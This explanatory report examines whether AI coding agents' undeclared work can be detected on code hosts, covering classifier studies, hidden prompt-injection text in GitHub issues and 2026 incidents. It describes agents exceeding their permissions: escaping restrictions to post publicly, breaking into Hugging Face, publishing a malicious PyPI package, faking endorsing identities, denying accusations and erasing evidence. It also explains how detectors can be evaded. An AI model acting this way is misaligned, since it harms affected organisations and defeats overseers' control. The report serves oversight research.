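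Horikawa and colleagues then compared agent commits with human commits of similar size and message length from the same project, programming language and month. On these pairs, XGBoost's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to chance, and TF-IDF's fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Copilot stayed easier to recognise, with AUCs of 0.692 for XGBoost and 0.737 for TF-IDF. An agent that wrote short messages and made small commits would therefore be much harder to find, especially if it was Claude Code.

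People's commits have also become more like agents'. Between the earliest and latest periods, people's commit messages grew longer and they changed more lines per file. A detector trained with human commits from late 2023 and 2024 had an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.792 for one trained with recent human commits. The trend may reflect people's use of AI, including some unlabelled agent work, but it makes agents harder to detect whatever its cause.

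### Agents missing from the training data

Horikawa and colleagues tested how a detector would handle an agent it wasn't trained on by leaving out one agent at a time, along with every project it appeared in. They trained XGBoost on the rest and set its cut-off without using data from the left-out agent.

| Agent left out | Its share of test commits | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
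| Claude Code | 6.0% | 0.702 | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Copilot | 1.8% | 0.706 | 4.7% | 25.0% |
| Cursor | 1.0% | 0.898 | 6.9% | 55.2% |
| Devin | 0.3% | 0.893 | 1.6% | 70.7% |
| Jules | 0.2% | 0.921 | 2.1% | 54.6% |

The detector missed 99.5% of Claude Code's commits, and its few flags were hardly more accurate than picking commits at random. The high AUCs for Cursor, Devin and Jules come from small samples, only 75 commits in Devin's case. They may also partly reflect the long Claude Code messages in the training data, because those three agents write long messages too. TF-IDF did worse on the two largest agents, with an AUC of 0.524 for Claude Code and 0.630 for Copilot. The words it had learned were evidently specific to particular agents.

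AgenTag can flag a pull request that resembles none of its known agents. When Ghaleb left out each agent in turn, the method distinguished the omitted agent from the known ones with a mean AUC of 0.837. He recommends using the result to choose pull requests for human review, not to decide authorship. The test included only agents' work. A person's pull request may also resemble none of the known agents, so a poor match alone wouldn't indicate a new agent.

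### Changes over time

Fingerprints also change as companies update their products. Ghaleb trained AgenTag on the earliest 70% of the agents' pull requests, which spanned about seven months in all, and tested it on the latest 30%. Macro-F1 for identifying the agent was 0.749, compared with 0.805 when the training and test sets both mixed early and late pull requests. Scores for Codex and Copilot, which had far more examples, fell less than those for the other three agents.

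Horikawa and colleagues covered a longer period. They trained XGBoost on commits from June 2025 and tested it, without retraining, on each later month. Its AUC for Copilot was 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The recovery shows that a detector doesn't necessarily get steadily worse with age. The researchers suggest that changes in Copilot's message templates were responsible for the fall and recovery. The share of Copilot's messages containing "Initial plan", the line it uses for its opening commit, fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April and later rose again.

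For Claude Code, the unchanged detector's AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.78, but it found at most 9.1% of the agent's commits in any later month. Its precision rose from 2.8% to 32.0% because Claude Code's share of the tested commits rose from 0.3% to 10.8%, so the increase doesn't show that the detector improved.

Retraining improved detection of some agents. With training data up to July 2026, XGBoost's AUC for Claude Code in August rose from 0.705 to 0.752, and TF-IDF's from 0.631 to 0.801. Copilot showed no clear gain. Retraining also requires new labelled commits, which exist only for agents whose users leave the signatures on.

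### Learning only from declared agents

All these studies depend on declared agents, which is their main weakness. Removing a trailer before training hides it from the detector, but the agent-written examples still come from developers who left the trailer on. Developers who leave Claude Code's trailer on have often kept its other defaults too, including the long commit messages, while those who switch it off may also shorten or rewrite the messages. A detector trained on the first group may learn that group's habits and miss the second group. Horikawa and colleagues warn that finding commits with masked signatures is a different task from finding undisclosed agent use.

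The detector may also learn a product's templates, which are hard to mask because even ordinary text can identify an agent. Copilot's cloud agent credits the person who assigned the task as co-author, and 85.2% of a sample of Copilot's messages had a co-author trailer, compared with 6.0% of human ones. Leaving these trailers and the "Initial plan" lines in place raised TF-IDF's AUC for Copilot on commits of similar size from 0.737 to 0.907. An organisation's private agent would have no reason to use either, so a high score on Copilot is weak evidence that the detector would find one.

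Khosravani and Mockus call agents that leave no mark in commits "silent". These agents are labelled as human in the training data, so the detector learns to classify their work as human.

AgenTag gave high scores to many of the mislabelled pull requests, even though they came from people's accounts and the detector had no access to the identifiers. This is the best evidence that detectors can find more than declared accounts. But the check was possible only because 334 of the pull requests still had identifiers, so it too tested the detector on people who had left them in.

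Ghaleb argues that an agent would have to change its whole way of describing its work to escape detection, which is hard to do without making the descriptions less useful. He concedes that it would be easier to add an instruction to a file such as CLAUDE.md to write plainly, like a person. Short commit messages are normal among human developers, so this would probably have few drawbacks. None of these studies tested how much such an instruction would reduce detection.

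None of the studies had either kind of data that a direct test would need. The first is commits whose authors had switched off the agent signatures but could prove that an agent took part, for example with session logs. The second is recent work by people who could show that they hadn't used an agent.

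## Incidents in which agents acted on code platforms without permission, and who noticed

The detector studies had no examples of undeclared agent work whose origin could later be proved. Incidents in 2026 supplied a few. In five of them, AI agents acted on public code platforms in ways that their operators or the people affected had not agreed to. In four of the five, the organisation running the agents later confirmed this from its own records. Five cases are too few to measure how well a detector works, but they show what strangers noticed, how soon, and whether the public traces led back to an operator.

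### A rejected change to matplotlib

In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun opened a pull request to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), it responded to an issue labelled "Good first issue" about a minor speed improvement. PC Gamer reports that the project had reserved the issue for human contributors, so Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The account then posted a link to a blog entry that accused him of gatekeeping and claimed he had rejected the code only because an AI agent sent it.

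Shambaugh noticed at once, because the account replied to him in public. Willison thought the pull request was clearly AI-generated. The account's profile also had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a common sign of OpenClaw, which lets people run AI agents with very little supervision. Many people run OpenClaw, so the emoji did not identify the person using it.

It is also unclear how independently the agent acted. The Decoder reported that the agent had researched Shambaugh's background and written the attack by itself. 404 Media called it an "alleged AI agent" and noted that a great deal of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had come from people posing as AI. A person could have asked for the blog entry or written it. The agent's session logs would probably settle the question, but only whoever ran the agent has them.

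### A welcome pull request that OpenAI had not allowed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for adjusting the size of the training steps. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions ask for a pull request on GitHub. Following the contest's instructions, the model got past the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet after about an hour and opened pull request 287 on the contest's public repository.

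OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but several participants had already seen it and used the idea. OpenAI lists six later records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, that cite the pull request. One of them also came from an AI, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The model found the pull request, built on it and credited it.

OpenAI doesn't give the date of the pull request, name the account that opened it or explain how staff noticed it. It is unclear whether the participants knew that an OpenAI model was responsible. They had little reason to ask, because the submission was useful, on topic and in the form the contest required. The only problem was that OpenAI had told the model to report somewhere else, an instruction nobody outside the company could see.

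### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets in repositories, much as GitHub hosts code. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were taking a cybersecurity test and had gone looking for the answers.

Some of the activity was public. OpenAI's later technical report describes a dataset, public at the time, that the agents used to send commands to the machines they controlled and collect the results. The machines checked it for new commands every five seconds. Agents also copied private data into public repositories, sometimes in encrypted pieces. A stranger could have found any of this, but neither company mentions anyone who did.

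Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the discovery to earlier that week, so detection took between two and five days. Staff used AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, and that the system appeared to be built on a tool for security research.

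Hugging Face could not identify the AI model, but suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Neither suggestion was quite right. Most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest came from its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which was running with reduced safeguards for the test. Even a victim with detailed logs of its own systems could therefore recognise an agent without learning whose it was.

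OpenAI did not suspect its own agents either. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company.

OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI found out it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same third-party account and the network name of an OpenAI server. The two companies compared their evidence nine days after the break-in began, and these clues established the connection. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

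OpenAI had missed earlier signs. From 12 May, agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for each other on an internal server. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the managers who dealt with a related outage in July didn't realise how significant it was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test but decided the test could continue. Ten weeks passed between the first note and the discovery on 20 July, although OpenAI had the logs throughout.

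On 26 May, agents in a separate run used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository and then a small web application on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and doesn't report that anyone noticed at the time.

Understanding why the agents behaved as they did required further access to OpenAI's records. For METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers from the two AI safety organisations worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days.

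### A malicious package on PyPI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which its models gained access to real organisations' systems. One involved PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install packages. The model, Mythos 5, was instructed to attack a fictional company and told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

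The public traces were a PyPI account registered with a free email address and a malicious package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 obtained the company's credentials and used them to enter more of its systems.

PyPI's own security systems removed the package automatically. They only had to detect that it was malicious, and Anthropic's report contains no sign that anyone at PyPI knew who had made it. Anthropic later gave PyPI the details.

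Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It examined 141,006 runs and found that six were involved in the incidents. On 27 July it notified the three affected organisations. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything. The earliest incidents dated from April, so some of the activity had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic doesn't give a date for the package.

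The transcripts connected the package to Anthropic and showed what the model was trying to do. Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but then convinced itself it was still in a simulation. None of this reasoning was visible on PyPI, where the package could equally have been a criminal's work.

### A pull request backed by false identities

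In a similar test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, an agent also running Mythos 5 opened a pull request containing malicious code on a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities to press for approval. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, describes a second account that posed as a human user endorsing the change. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the agent's activity to between 25 and 28 July.

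A member of the public spotted the malicious code and, according to AISI, opened it in an isolated environment. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), citing Reuters, identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, and the project as myNetwork. Demir warned the maintainer, who rejected the change. The agent denied the accusation and rewrote the branch's history to remove the evidence, according to *Claude Mythos 5 AI Exposes Advanced Supply Chain Risks*, a blog post by the security company Rescana. Rescana says the whole attempt lasted 34 hours.

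AISI's staff found the pull request through a security alert. On the morning of 28 July, their monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Demir noticed the pull request before AISI stopped the agent, since it replied to his warning while still running, and he probably noticed before AISI's staff did.

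Demir and the maintainer could reject the code without knowing who had sent it. AISI used its own records to connect the accounts to its test, then notified GitHub and the affected users before publishing its report on 4 August. Its review covered 122 runs with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

AISI and GitHub also removed material that the agent had left behind. This was sensible, since some of it was malicious, but researchers can no longer study all of the traces in public. The same is true of the PyPI package.

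### How much outsiders noticed

The table compares the five cases.

| Case | First outsiders to notice | How soon | What tied the activity to an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | the maintainer | at once | profile pointed to OpenClaw, not to a person |
| NanoGPT speedrun | contest participants, who used the idea | before OpenAI closed it | OpenAI's own disclosure |
| Hugging Face | the company's monitoring | 2 to 5 days | OpenAI's files, matched with Hugging Face's evidence |
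| PyPI package | the registry's automatic checks | about an hour | Anthropic's test transcripts |
| myNetwork | a student | within 3 days | AISI's records |

Outsiders saw at least part of the activity in all five cases, and in four they recognised that something was wrong. They clearly identified an agent in only two, matplotlib and Hugging Face. In the four cases with a confirmed operator, the operator provided the confirmation. Confirmation in the Hugging Face case also required the victim's evidence, because the clues were divided between two companies' private records.

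Harm attracted more attention than signs of AI authorship did. The student, PyPI and Hugging Face were responding to malicious code or an intrusion, and would have had reason to act even if a person had been responsible. At matplotlib, however, the signs of AI authorship mattered because the issue was open only to people.

The table can't show how often outsiders notice unauthorised agents, because it includes only incidents that were discovered and disclosed. Three of the four organisations that published reports voluntarily reported on their own agents. Anthropic found the incidents in its report by searching its old transcripts after OpenAI's announcement, and they might otherwise still be unknown. AISI is now auditing its own past tests for the same reason.

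Operators can count how many of their own runs went wrong, but outsiders normally know neither the number of runs nor the number of incidents. Anthropic found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in 12. The difference is weak evidence about the models, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had misconfigured some tasks so that they looked impossible.

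Incidents that cause damage or a quarrel are also more likely to become public than useful work. The speedrun pull request would probably not be on the list if OpenAI hadn't written about it. A concealed program that made competent changes would look more like that case than like the other four.

### Hidden text written for agents

A systematic search can find traces of agents even if nobody has complained. Some of those traces are messages that people or agents write for other agents. During the AISI test, for example, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts.

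In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for messages of this kind hidden from human readers. GitHub lets people put hidden comments in the text of an issue or pull request. These don't appear on the displayed page, but an agent usually receives the raw text, which includes them. Someone can therefore show a maintainer an ordinary bug report while giving the maintainer's agent instructions.

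The researchers collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They added about 48 million earlier items and comments from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events. After they filtered out known bots and the routine markers that apps leave, 4.9 million items still had hidden text, most of it notes to human editors or disabled text. AI models picked out the parts aimed at agents, and the researchers checked every remaining case by hand. They confirmed 2,281 findings in 435 repositories, about 16 per million items.

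When the researchers searched a month of data for suspicious phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates left after filtering were false alarms, many of them from people discussing such attacks. Without a check against each project's own templates, the researchers would also have wrongly blamed people who had merely filled in a form for 60% of the findings that the AI models had confirmed.

| Use of the hidden text | Findings | What it does |
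|---|---|---|
| Steering a project's own agents | about 1,520 (calculated) | records claims on tasks, hand-overs, progress and instructions |
| Changing what agents write | 374 | sets the language, tone or format of an AI reviewer |
| Defence | 345 | keeps agents out of parts meant for people, or makes them identify themselves |
| Attack | 43 | tries to turn someone else's agent against its owner |

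Attacks were rare, about one in 3.3 million items, but more than half were aimed at agents that maintainers used to sort issues, review code or run checks. In July, an apparently ordinary bug report in Google's Gemini CLI project contained hidden text instructing the project's own agent to leak an access token. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small model followed the instructions in 19% of them. After the researchers removed the hidden comments, no model followed the instructions in any of the attacks.

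The most common use of these markers, steering a project's own agents, was also the fastest-growing, increasing fivefold in four months. For example, one agent can record that it has taken a task, and another can later read how far it got. The projects presumably add them for convenience, but the markers also leave a public trace of automation that commits usually lack. A series of markers can show several agents dividing up the work, whereas a commit may show only that an agent took part.

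However, a marker doesn't prove that an agent wrote it, because anyone who can comment on an issue can write one. In 10 projects, the researchers found 47 markers that recorded approvals or skipped checks, which an outsider could imitate.

Most projects that use agents leave no such markers. Nakibly and Babo found hidden text for agents in only 435 repositories across GitHub, while Robbes and colleagues found signs of agents in more than 28,000 projects. Agents can also coordinate where the public can't see, as OpenAI's agents did when they left notes on an internal server.

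The public archives that researchers often use are also becoming less complete. In August 2026, GH Archive held only about 2% as many issues as Nakibly and Babo collected directly from GitHub. It has not included pull request descriptions since 9 October 2025, so anyone searching later descriptions for hidden text has to collect them from GitHub.

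## Could code-hosting data reveal an undeclared agent program?

Most of the 2026 incidents came to light because an agent caused harm or a quarrel, or because its operator published a report. An organisation that quietly ran competent agents would give outsiders neither. To expose its program from the data on a code host, an investigator would need four things to be true:

- The program acts on a public platform.
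- Its activity leaves a trace that others can read.
- The trace differs from those of ordinary people using commercial agents.
- Something ties the trace to an organisation.

If any one of these is false, the program stays hidden. For example, an investigator who could prove that an AI wrote a pull request would still not know whether it came from a student with a subscription or a company with a thousand agents.

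### Does the program act in public?

Many undeclared agent programs wouldn't show up in public code-hosting data, because an organisation that uses agents to build its own products or run its own experiments can keep the code in private repositories or on its own servers. The detector studies provide little evidence about private work. Ghaleb didn't test his first classifier on private repositories, where he thinks agents may behave differently, and Horikawa and colleagues drew their commits from mature, active public projects.

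Even a program that publishes code doesn't have to use GitHub. Khosravani and Mockus identified 2,027 other code hosts while trying to fill the gaps in their archive, which had not previously tracked 1,500 of them. Code on a small host is public, but few people are likely to look at it.

A concealed program might still work in public. It may need a fix in an open-source library it depends on, or its operator may want to see how real maintainers respond to the agents. An agent may also post publicly against its instructions, as OpenAI's model did when it opened a pull request in the NanoGPT speedrun instead of reporting on Slack.

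Such escapes appear to be rare. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, about one run in 23,500 led to unauthorised access. If a concealed program's agents escaped at that rate, nearly all of its activity would stay out of public view. The rate could be quite different outside cybersecurity tests, and some escapes leave no trace on a code host.

### Does the activity leave a readable trace?

An agent's name is the easiest trace to read and to remove. Anthropic seems to have built a tool for removing it. When the source code of Claude Code leaked in March 2026, programmers found an "undercover mode". Finisky's *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* reports that this mode leaves out the co-author trailer and the "Generated with Claude Code" line, and that the model's instructions don't mention which model it is. Only Anthropic's internal versions contain the mode.

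AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code source code leaked what we found inside* (2026) says the mode is meant to keep the AI from accidentally revealing internal information when Anthropic's employees work on public projects. A company has an ordinary reason to want this, since a commit message could reveal the name of an unreleased model. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that the mode may also let Anthropic test advanced models.

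The leaked code shows what the mode can do, but not how often employees used it or how closely they supervised the agent. An employee who gets help from an unnamed agent is not an undeclared agent program, but such a program could also omit its agents' names, and researchers who search for those names would count its commits as human. Outsiders learned about the mode from the leaked code, which suggests that the commits had not revealed it.

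An agent's style is harder to remove than its name, and detectors that use only style do better than chance. However, they are trained on agents that declare themselves, so a private agent would be missing from their training data. In one test, a detector trained without Claude Code's commits missed 99.5% of them.

Ghaleb expects that evasion would take sophisticated knowledge of what the classifier measures and would account for only a small share of undisclosed agent use. That is plausible for developers in general, since most have no reason to evade detection, but an organisation hiding a program would. The necessary knowledge is also now public, because the research shows that long commit messages are the main giveaway.

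Horikawa and colleagues recommend that companies building agents record authorship in signed data attached to each commit, so that the record survives editing and squash merges. This would make honest operators' records more reliable, but an organisation that builds its own agent, or controls the version it runs, could leave the signature out.

### Does the trace differ from ordinary agent use?

The most serious difficulty remains even if a program works in public and a detector recognises its style. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000,000 pull requests come from a concealed program, and a detector finds 90% of AI-written pull requests and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. That is much better than any detector has managed on a realistic mixture of human and AI-written pull requests.

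If people wrote all the other pull requests without AI help, the detector would flag 450 of the program's pull requests and 9,995 human ones, for a precision of 4.3%.

Suppose 200,000 of the other pull requests are ordinary undeclared agent work, by developers who used a commercial tool and didn't mention it. The detector correctly flags 90% of these too.

| | No ordinary agent use | 200,000 ordinary agent pull requests |
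|---|---|---|
| Flagged, from the program | 450 | 450 |
| Flagged, ordinary agent work | 0 | 180,000 |
| Flagged, human work | 9,995 | 7,995 |
| All flagged | 10,445 | 188,445 |
| Share from the program | 4.3% | 0.24% |

A better detector would hardly help, because detecting AI use doesn't show whether the work belongs to a concealed program. Even a perfect detector would flag all 200,500 AI-written pull requests, and 0.25% of them would come from the program.

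Nobody knows the true share of undeclared agent work, so 20% may be too high or too low. But even with 50,000 ordinary agent pull requests instead of 200,000, only 0.8% of the flags would come from the program.

Checking the flags by hand wouldn't solve the problem either. At ten minutes each, 188,445 flags would take more than 31,000 hours, and a reader often couldn't even tell whether an AI was involved. Ghaleb read the 40 pull requests labelled human that his detector scored as most AI-like. Fourteen named an AI tool, and another 16 had the structured layout and commit style typical of agents. The other ten were inconclusive.

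### Pooling contributions from one account

Detection works better on accounts than on single contributions, because an account that belongs to an agent should keep producing flags. The gain depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if the account is of the kind sought, divided by its probability if the account is not. In the example, the likelihood ratio of one flag is 90% ÷ 1%, or 90. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

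odds afterwards = odds before × ratio of the first item × ratio of the second item × …

Suppose the million pull requests come from 50,000 accounts with 20 each, so the program has 25 accounts, and leave out ordinary agent use for now. Before any test, the odds that a given account belongs to the program are 25 to 49,975, or about 1 to 2,000. If the detector flags one pull request from the account, the probability rises to 4.3%, as before. If two are tested and both are flagged, the probability is about 80%, and with three out of three it is 99.7%.

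Pooling an account's commits helps a weak detector even more. The most precise detector Horikawa and colleagues tested found about half of the agents' commits and flagged about 6% of human ones, so one flag has a likelihood ratio of only 8. A commit without a flag has a ratio of about 0.54, which counts slightly against an agent. If the detector flagged 10 of an account's 20 commits, multiplying the ratios would imply that this result was nearly two million times as likely from an agent as from a person.

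The classifier that Golzadeh and colleagues built for older bots similarly judged an account on all its comments together. Nobody seems to have measured how much this approach improves the detection of coding agents. Horikawa and colleagues scored single commits, and Ghaleb scored single pull requests.

The real gain would be smaller because the multiplication assumes the detector's mistakes are independent. Someone who habitually writes long, tidy commit messages will look like an agent every time. If the 1% false positive rate came entirely from 1% of people whose work the detector always flags, 20 flags would be hardly more informative than one.

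The next table shows the effect of selecting every account with at least 10 flags among its 20 pull requests. This rule catches nearly all of the program's 25 accounts.

| Source of the mistakes about human work | Human accounts picked out | Share of picked accounts from the program |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, separately for each pull request | almost none | nearly 100% |
| Half from chance, half from 0.5% of people who are always flagged | about 250 | 9% |
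| All from 1% of people who are always flagged | about 500 | 5% |

The truth is probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top. The detectors rely mostly on message length, which is a habit of a person or a project, so their mistakes are likely to repeat. Comparing an account's work across several projects would remove some of these repeated mistakes, such as those caused by one project's template.

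Pooling also has the same limit as the perfect detector. If ordinary undeclared agent users hold 10,000 of the accounts and the program holds 25, even flawless pooling would pick out all 10,025. To reach a 50% chance that one of these accounts belongs to the program, an investigator would need further evidence that is 400 times as common in the program's accounts as in those of ordinary agent users (a likelihood ratio of 400).

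### Links between accounts

Connections between accounts might supply that evidence. In the myNetwork case, for example, the agent used a second identity to endorse its own pull request. UK AISI counts this as the most serious of the 19 unsanctioned actions it found. Other possible links are unusual phrases shared by several accounts, matching hours of activity, or a habit of working on the same projects in turn.

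Links between accounts are powerful evidence because a program's accounts would all connect to each other. The 10,025 accounts that use agents form about 50 million pairs. If an unusual link occurs by chance in one pair in 100,000, about 500 pairs will be linked by chance. If the program's 25 accounts all share the link, they will form 300 linked pairs among themselves.

Fewer than half of the linked pairs would then come from the program. The chance links would be scattered, mostly joining two accounts with no other connection, while the program's links would connect the same 25 accounts to one another. A group that large would almost never form by chance, so it would stand out even though no single link would. This seems to be the strongest statistical case for finding a program in public data.

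Ordinary groups of users can form similar clusters. Colleagues at one company keep the same hours and may give their agents the same instructions. Students on a course may also share instructions, as may strangers who copied a popular AGENTS.md file. A cluster shows that the accounts have something in common, but the reason may be innocent.

Existing tools for linking identities aren't designed for people who are hiding. The archive that Khosravani and Mockus used has grouped about 38 million combinations of names and email addresses into individual developers. It links two combinations if they share something distinctive, such as an unusual name or the part of the email address before the @. This works for a developer who uses several computers and misspells their own address. If an organisation invented 25 unrelated names, there would be nothing to match.

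### Unfamiliar fingerprints, model names and mistakes

An investigator could also look for work that seems to come from an agent, but not from any on the market. Ghaleb's detector can do this to some extent. In tests that left out one known agent at a time, its AUC ranged from about 0.80 for Claude Code to 0.91 for Devin, with a mean of 0.837.

By a rough calculation, that is far short of the ratio of 400. If the scores of known and unfamiliar agents followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of known agents' pull requests would catch about 17% of the new agent's, so one flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 17. Several flags on one account would be stronger evidence, but again only if the mistakes were independent. They would not be if, for example, a developer had told Claude Code to write in an odd style, because every pull request would then look unfamiliar.

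The method may be more useful after someone has found part of a program by other means. Ghaleb showed that his detector can learn to recognise a new agent from ten labelled pull requests without retraining, with an average F1 of 0.55. That score is too low to decide individual cases, but the detector could help investigators choose where to look next.

The name of an unreleased model in a commit message would be a much stronger clue, since ordinary users don't have access to the model. According to Finisky, this kind of leak is one of the risks that led Anthropic to build the undercover mode. But anyone who has read about a codename can type it into a commit message, and even a genuine name might come from one employee trying out a new model rather than from a concealed program.

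Operators' mistakes could reveal more than any classifier, and a large program gives operators many chances to make them. If one run in 10,000 left a revealing mistake in public, a program with 10,000 runs would have a 63% chance of leaving at least one. The incidents include several examples, such as the agent at AISI that publicly posted offers of cooperation with instructions for reusing its accounts. Someone still has to notice the mistake and understand it, preferably before the operator removes the evidence.

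### What the public sees and what only the host holds

Public data is weakest at linking activity to an organisation. The details in a commit are self-reported, and the push record identifies only an account, which can belong to anyone. The agent's operator has more information than the host, which has more than the public.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| commits, pull requests, comments, push times | the public | style, volume, timing, which accounts support each other |
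| logins, network addresses, access tokens, registration and payment details | the code host | which accounts share a machine, a network or a payer |
| instructions, session logs, model versions | the operator or the agent's vendor | whether an agent acted, on whose orders and with how much supervision |

A host has to know a connection's network address to answer it, and it checks a password, key or access token before it accepts a push. Suppose 25 accounts have different names and habits and work on different projects, but all connect from one company's network or are paid for with the same bank card. An ordinary set of 25 agent users would almost never share a network or card unless they were colleagues. The host could then ask whether the company had declared its agents, which is much easier to answer than whether an AI wrote a given line.

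Such records were useful in the Hugging Face investigation, where the two companies compared private evidence to establish a connection that neither the public nor an authorship classifier could have made.

Host records have gaps too. An agent that runs on a vendor's cloud service connects from the vendor's machines, so thousands of unrelated customers may appear to share a network. A careful operator could use such a service, or rent a separate connection for each account, to hide that its accounts are related. The records also cover only the host's own systems, so they can show that a machine in a company's network sent a change, but not whether an autonomous agent or an employee was using the machine.

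Outsiders can't search these records and shouldn't expect to, because doing so would expose the private activity of millions of ordinary developers. A regulator would need the legal power to request them and some grounds for doing so. The host may also have a conflict of interest. For example, Microsoft owns GitHub, sells its own coding agent, and may count the suspected organisation among its customers or competitors.

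### Proposals to check AI developers from outside

In 2025 and 2026 several researchers proposed using public traces to check on AI systems or their developers, but none of their examples come from code hosts. The most developed proposal is from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of AI systems scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that their developers or users don't share.

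Researchers collected more than 183,000 posts from the social network X that included a screenshot of, or link to, a session with an AI system. They scored each post for how clearly it showed scheming or related behavior, such as an agent ignoring a direct instruction, and removed duplicates. This left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold over that period, while the number of posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so wider discussion alone doesn't easily explain the increase.

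Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that anyone can do this work, because it needs no secret information, legal powers or agreement with an AI company. It can also produce a warning within minutes, whereas the EU's AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident. They also suggest looking for indirect signs of what agents do, such as market activity that might show agents gathering money for a hidden purpose. Searching a code host for unexplained agents would be a similar approach.

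However, their method depends on users who notice something odd and post it. Those users know they are using an AI, and they have the transcript. In an undeclared program, only the organisation's staff would see the transcripts. Maintainers who receive the agents' work might post complaints, but they could show only the work itself.

*We should start looking for scheming in the wild* makes the related proposal of monitoring ordinary use of AI models, including developers' internal use of their own models. That would cover the places where a concealed program is most likely to run. But developers hold the records of their internal use, so this would help only if the developer is willing to look and to tell others what it finds.

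The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* shows how officials could use uncertain signs without treating each one as proof. Its five warning levels run from 0 to 4. Level 0 means no signs, level 1 means signs that appear only in research or tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The signs concern the behaviour of AI systems, such as getting around a shutdown, and not organisations that hide them. A similar scale for concealed programs might put a strange cluster of accounts near the bottom and matching network records near the top.

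Research on verifying international agreements requires stronger evidence because it assumes that the other side is trying to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers states that may spend billions of dollars on evading checks. A sign that anyone can remove by changing a setting is of little use for detecting cheating by such a state.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes a similar view of public information in general. It describes six main layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate devices that monitor the chips, and three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. It lists public information among 15 supplementary methods, which it considers either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. Its example is news or social media posts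 that reveal the construction of a hidden data centre.

The stronger methods could answer questions that code-hosting data can't. For instance, an AI chip could sign a certificate that a particular model had produced a particular text. According to the paper, a limited version of this already exists, but it is doubtful that the security features of current chips are robust. Devices that monitor chips from outside are less precise, and the paper describes them as suited to agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. A modest agent program might stay within that amount, since opening a few hundred pull requests takes far less computing than training a large model.

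Methods that rely on people work best against large projects, because many employees know the secret. The paper counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A program in which agents do most of the work might need only a few trusted staff, and the paper acknowledges that automation could weaken these methods. One possible remedy it mentions is to require that AI systems doing engineering work be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but the people running a secret program could remove that training.

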